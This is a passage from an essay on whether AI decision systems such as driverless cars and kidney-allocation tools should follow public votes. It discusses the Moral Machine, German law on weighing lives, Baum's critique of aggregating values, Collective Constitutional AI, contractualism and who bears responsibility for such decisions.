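Researchers can respond by asking the public about policies. Bigman and Gray asked whether cars should ignore personal features, and Krügel and Uhl asked how cars should distribute risk in ordinary traffic. Jaques herself wonders whether someone could build an equally enjoyable game about the structural questions. So her argument counts against the Moral Machine's questions much more than against asking people. But judging a policy takes more effort than choosing between two pictures, and most people would need help to foresee its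 consequences.

Other critics object that such crashes hardly ever happen. Roff (2018) argues in *The folly of trolleys* that, given how driverless cars work, many design choices matter far more morally than the trolley problem. Prospect's *Driverless cars and a new kind of trolley problem* quotes a reply that the trolley problem is an abstraction that captures trade-offs, and that even a car's position in its lane can shift risk between cyclists, passengers and pedestrians.

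The reply gives a reason to study the trade-offs, but not to rely on the Moral Machine's answers. People who would kill one person to save five may have quite different views about moving half a metre closer to a cyclist. Hölzer, of the Hamburg University of Technology, notes that the literature still focuses on crashes in which harm is unavoidable and the car has to choose who suffers it.

The choice between two crashes also comes late in a system's development. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, argue that the public should have a say throughout development, including in the training data and the system's objectives as well as its final behaviour. The first decision on their list is whether to build the system at all, since the best solution may not involve technology. Users of the Moral Machine were asked whom a driverless car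 should hit, but not whether they wanted such cars in their city.

### Discrimination and the German rule

Four of the Moral Machine's nine attributes are personal features of the potential victims: age, gender, fitness and social status. In 2017 the German ethics commission banned distinctions based on personal features, including age, gender and physical or mental constitution, though it said that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries in general may be justifiable. In 2021 the German parliament added a similar ban to its road traffic law. Under that law, a car's software may not weigh human lives by personal features when the car cannot avoid endangering one or another.

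A car that followed the judgements of the Moral Machine's users could break German law. An elected parliament also speaks for the public, so this is not necessarily a conflict between experts and the public. A parliament can hear objections and amend a bill before passing it, while the Moral Machine only recorded people's answers to sets of 13 dilemmas.

Jaques adds that the website helps produce the bias it records. If a dilemma describes two people only as a large woman and a fit man, users have little else on which to base a choice, and the description suggests that fitness matters. The categories are also weak evidence of anyone's value to society. A "criminal" could be a mass murderer or someone convicted of using marijuana, and a car could not tell a cancer researcher from a homeless person by their clothes.

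Designers could remove the forbidden features before anyone votes. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that features such as gender and profession may be contentious. But their model counts male athletes, female doctors and 18 other types of character separately, so a designer could not remove gender by deleting a single weight. To comply with the German rule, the designer would have to merge the human types. The model could then use only the numbers of people and pets, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether they were crossing legally.

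Removing features overrules some of the voters, but a vote can still be fair within limits set outside it, provided someone can justify those limits. Democracies also limit majorities, and Jaques cites the protection of minorities in the US Constitution.

The right limits may differ between uses. The German rule prohibits distinctions by age in crashes, yet most of the people Freedman and colleagues asked thought age should count in kidney allocation. The years of life at stake don't alone justify this difference, because a younger patient would gain more years from a transplant, but a child killed by a car also loses more years than a pensioner. Anyone who accepts age as a reason in hospitals and rejects it on the road needs another argument, which counting opinions cannot provide.

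### Three choices a designer cannot hand over

Baum argues that society has no single moral view for a machine to discover. The designer first has to decide whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation), and the result depends on these decisions.

**Standing.** If a driverless car learns its preferred speed from its passengers, they save time while everyone else suffers the extra pollution and has no say. Baum cites a study in which the energy efficiency of driverless cars varied by 13 percent depending on their programming. Even if everyone could vote, the designer would have to decide who counts as "everyone". About a quarter of humanity is under 15, and neither future generations nor animals can answer surveys. The designer would have to choose someone to speak for them.

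The method used to measure people's values can greatly affect the result. Baum imagines an environmentalist who likes to drive fast. A system that watches her driving will learn to speed, while one that gives her a questionnaire will learn to save energy, and either method could be defended as measuring her real values. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how people value the future, in which the annual discount rate ranged from −6 percent to infinity. At −6 percent, preventing one death ten years from now is worth as much as preventing 1.9 deaths today, while at an infinite rate it is worth nothing.

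Some people hold values that they refuse to trade against anything else. Baum gives the example of one person who thinks nobody may pollute excessively and another who thinks nobody may restrict how people drive. If both views have infinite weight, adding them up makes no sense. The random utility models used for self-driving cars and kidney allocation have the same difficulty, because a designer who caps the weights treats a firm principle as only a strong preference.

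The designer cannot avoid these questions by asking the public to answer them, because that would require another vote, with its own rules about who votes and how votes are counted. Baum gives the example of women in many countries, who first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. He concludes that the abstention defence fails completely. The procedural defence still holds in a weaker form, because voting reduces how far designers impose their own views but cannot remove their influence.

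That conclusion seems right, though it is less damaging than it may sound. Every democracy began with rules that its voters had not chosen, and many have improved those rules since. Bachmann and colleagues suggest giving such questions to a deliberative council advised by experts. Someone still has to appoint the council, but a public body that must give reasons and can revise its decisions is better than a programmer who may not notice they have made a choice. Baum also recognises that his questions apply to machines that don't use votes. A designer who programs a machine to maximise welfare must still decide whether the welfare of animals and future people counts.

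Each of the three questions also gives people a way to manipulate the result. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, describes how designers could give standing only to their allies, ask loaded questions or divide voters into groups that favour the outcome they want. People outside the design process could instead change the population whose values are counted. In his most extreme example, someone kills everybody who disagrees with them, and a machine that follows the values of the living then adopts the killer's values.

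Some influence on people's values is harmless or good, as education usually is. Distinguishing it from manipulation requires a moral standard independent of the vote, because manipulation can corrupt the vote itself. This is another reason to set limits on a voting system from outside it.

### Raw, informed and deliberated judgement

Many objections to following public opinion apply only when that opinion is hasty or prejudiced. A designer could try to use the judgements people would make if they were better informed and less biased. Sinnott-Armstrong and his fellow philosopher Joshua August Skorburg proposed this for kidney allocation in 2021. Their method starts from people's moral judgements and is meant to correct them for ignorance, confusion and bias.

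Some corrections seem easy to defend because the people being corrected would probably accept them. If people reject a patient because they wrongly believe that a past cancer makes a transplant useless, a designer can give them the facts and ask again. If they say that a patient's race should never matter but choose differently when they see it, the designer can hide the patient's race.

Some corrections to people's moral judgements are harder to defend. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether the "true" values behind people's imperfect answers correspond to anything real, and whether someone could abuse such corrections to remove inconvenient feedback. For example, a designer who thinks age should not count may be tempted to classify every preference for the young as a bias.

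More reflection does not guarantee a better view. Baum's example is the philosopher David Benatar, who concluded through careful reasoning that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. Baum thinks common sense was better than careful thought here. Benatar would reply that Baum is assuming the answer, and their disagreement shows how hard it is to judge an idealised view without relying on an ordinary one.

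If votes are evidence of the right choice, discussion can also make the majority less reliable, because people may come to share the same errors even as each becomes more accurate. If discussion leads all 101 voters to one view that is right 75 percent of the time, their majority is right 75 percent of the time, down from 98 percent when they judged separately. One way to limit this loss is to give people facts and arguments and then have them vote privately.

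If voting is instead meant to be a fair procedure, idealisation denies people a say, however wise the correction. Suppose someone chose patient A, but a program counts their vote for B because it predicts they would have chosen B if they had thought more clearly. They could regain their say by seeing the corrected model and accepting or rejecting it, as some participants in the food-donation project did when they chose between two models of their own views.

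Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, asked the public about general principles instead of cases. About 1,000 Americans wrote and voted on statements about how a language model should behave. The organisers kept statements supported across groups with different opinions, turned them into a written constitution and trained a model to follow it. They reported that this model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics.

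The project partly meets Jaques's demand that people judge policies. But participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements without replying to them, so they had little chance to deliberate. Requiring each statement to have support across groups was also a choice about how to combine votes. It favours principles that few people object to, which may be too general to settle a hard case. For example, nearly everyone can agree that a model should be fair, but a hospital can't work out from that principle whether age should count.

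### Agreement instead of voting

Contractualism is a family of moral theories that judge a rule by whether the people who live under it could agree to it. Voting measures how many people favour a rule, while contractualists ask what reasons each person would have to reject it. Suppose a rule that cars need not give way to wheelchair users would save 70 of 100 people a minute on their journeys, and the other 30 use wheelchairs. The rule could win by 70 votes to 30, but a contractualist would reject it because losing a minute is a much smaller complaint than being unable to cross the road.

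Jaques reasons similarly when she says nobody could claim that elderly people have less right than others to go to the shops. Her objection does not depend on how many elderly people there are.

In 2025, Sydney Levine and colleagues proposed resource-rational contractualism, in which an AI system aims for the agreement that the people affected would reach under suitable conditions. Working out such an agreement often takes too much time or other resources, so the system would approximate it with simpler methods and use more resources where accuracy matters more. For instance, it might follow an established rule in a routine case and simulate a negotiation in an unusual one.

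This approach protects minorities better than majority voting does, and it gives the losing side a reason for the decision instead of a vote count. But it has trouble with the hardest cases. If two patients need the same kidney, each has an equally strong reason to reject a rule that gives it to the other. They might agree to a lottery, or to a rule they would both have accepted before knowing which patient they would be, but these two methods can lead to different decisions.

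A simulated agreement depends on the same kinds of choices as a simulated vote. The designer has to decide who takes part, what they know, what they want and what happens if they fail to agree. Survey data would help with some of these choices, since it is hard to predict what people would accept without knowing what they care about. So contractualism may work better as a check on voting than as a replacement for it. The system could rule out any option to which someone has an overwhelming objection, then hold a vote on the rest.

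### Who answers for the decision

Suppose a car follows a model of 1.3 million people's moral judgements and kills a pedestrian whom it could have saved by killing someone else. It is hard to blame the voters, because none of them knew about this crash, each had a negligible influence on the result, and the model may have misrepresented many of them. They also can't correct the outcome, since they only answered questions on a website years ago and have no power over the car.

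Voters in an ordinary election do not personally answer for each government decision, but they choose officials who do and whom they can later remove. Modelled voters produce a decision directly, so unless someone else takes responsibility for it, the family of a pedestrian harmed by that decision will have nobody to hold to account.

Responsibility most plausibly lies with the organisations that chose to use the system and could have changed it or switched it off. A manufacturer that installs a voting program has adopted its results in advance, much as a hospital adopts an allocation policy. The designers share responsibility because they chose whose judgements to count, how to measure them and how to combine them, and so does a regulator that approved the system. Public support might show that these organisations acted reasonably, but it doesn't transfer the decision to the public.

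Whoever is responsible for a decision also has to explain it. Fioravanti and colleagues suggest that a designer can cite the properties of the voting rule to explain why the system made a particular decision. This is useful to an auditor who wants to know whether the rule treated all the alternatives alike. It would mean much less to a patient who wants to know why someone else got the kidney, because the rule would be just as neutral and monotonic if the decision had gone the other way.

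The hospital could explain its decision better by naming the considerations that decided the case, such as waiting time or years of life gained, and saying why it accepts them as good reasons. It would also need to record which models voted and what weights they used, so that someone could find a mistake and the patient could appeal.

Keeping a person in charge, like the dispatcher in the food-donation system, makes responsibility clearer, but only if that person has the time, information and authority to disagree. A busy dispatcher may come to approve whatever is at the top of the list, and would take the blame for decisions that the models had in effect made. There is no time to consult anyone during a car crash, so the car's manufacturer and regulator have to accept responsibility for the rule it follows before it goes on the road.
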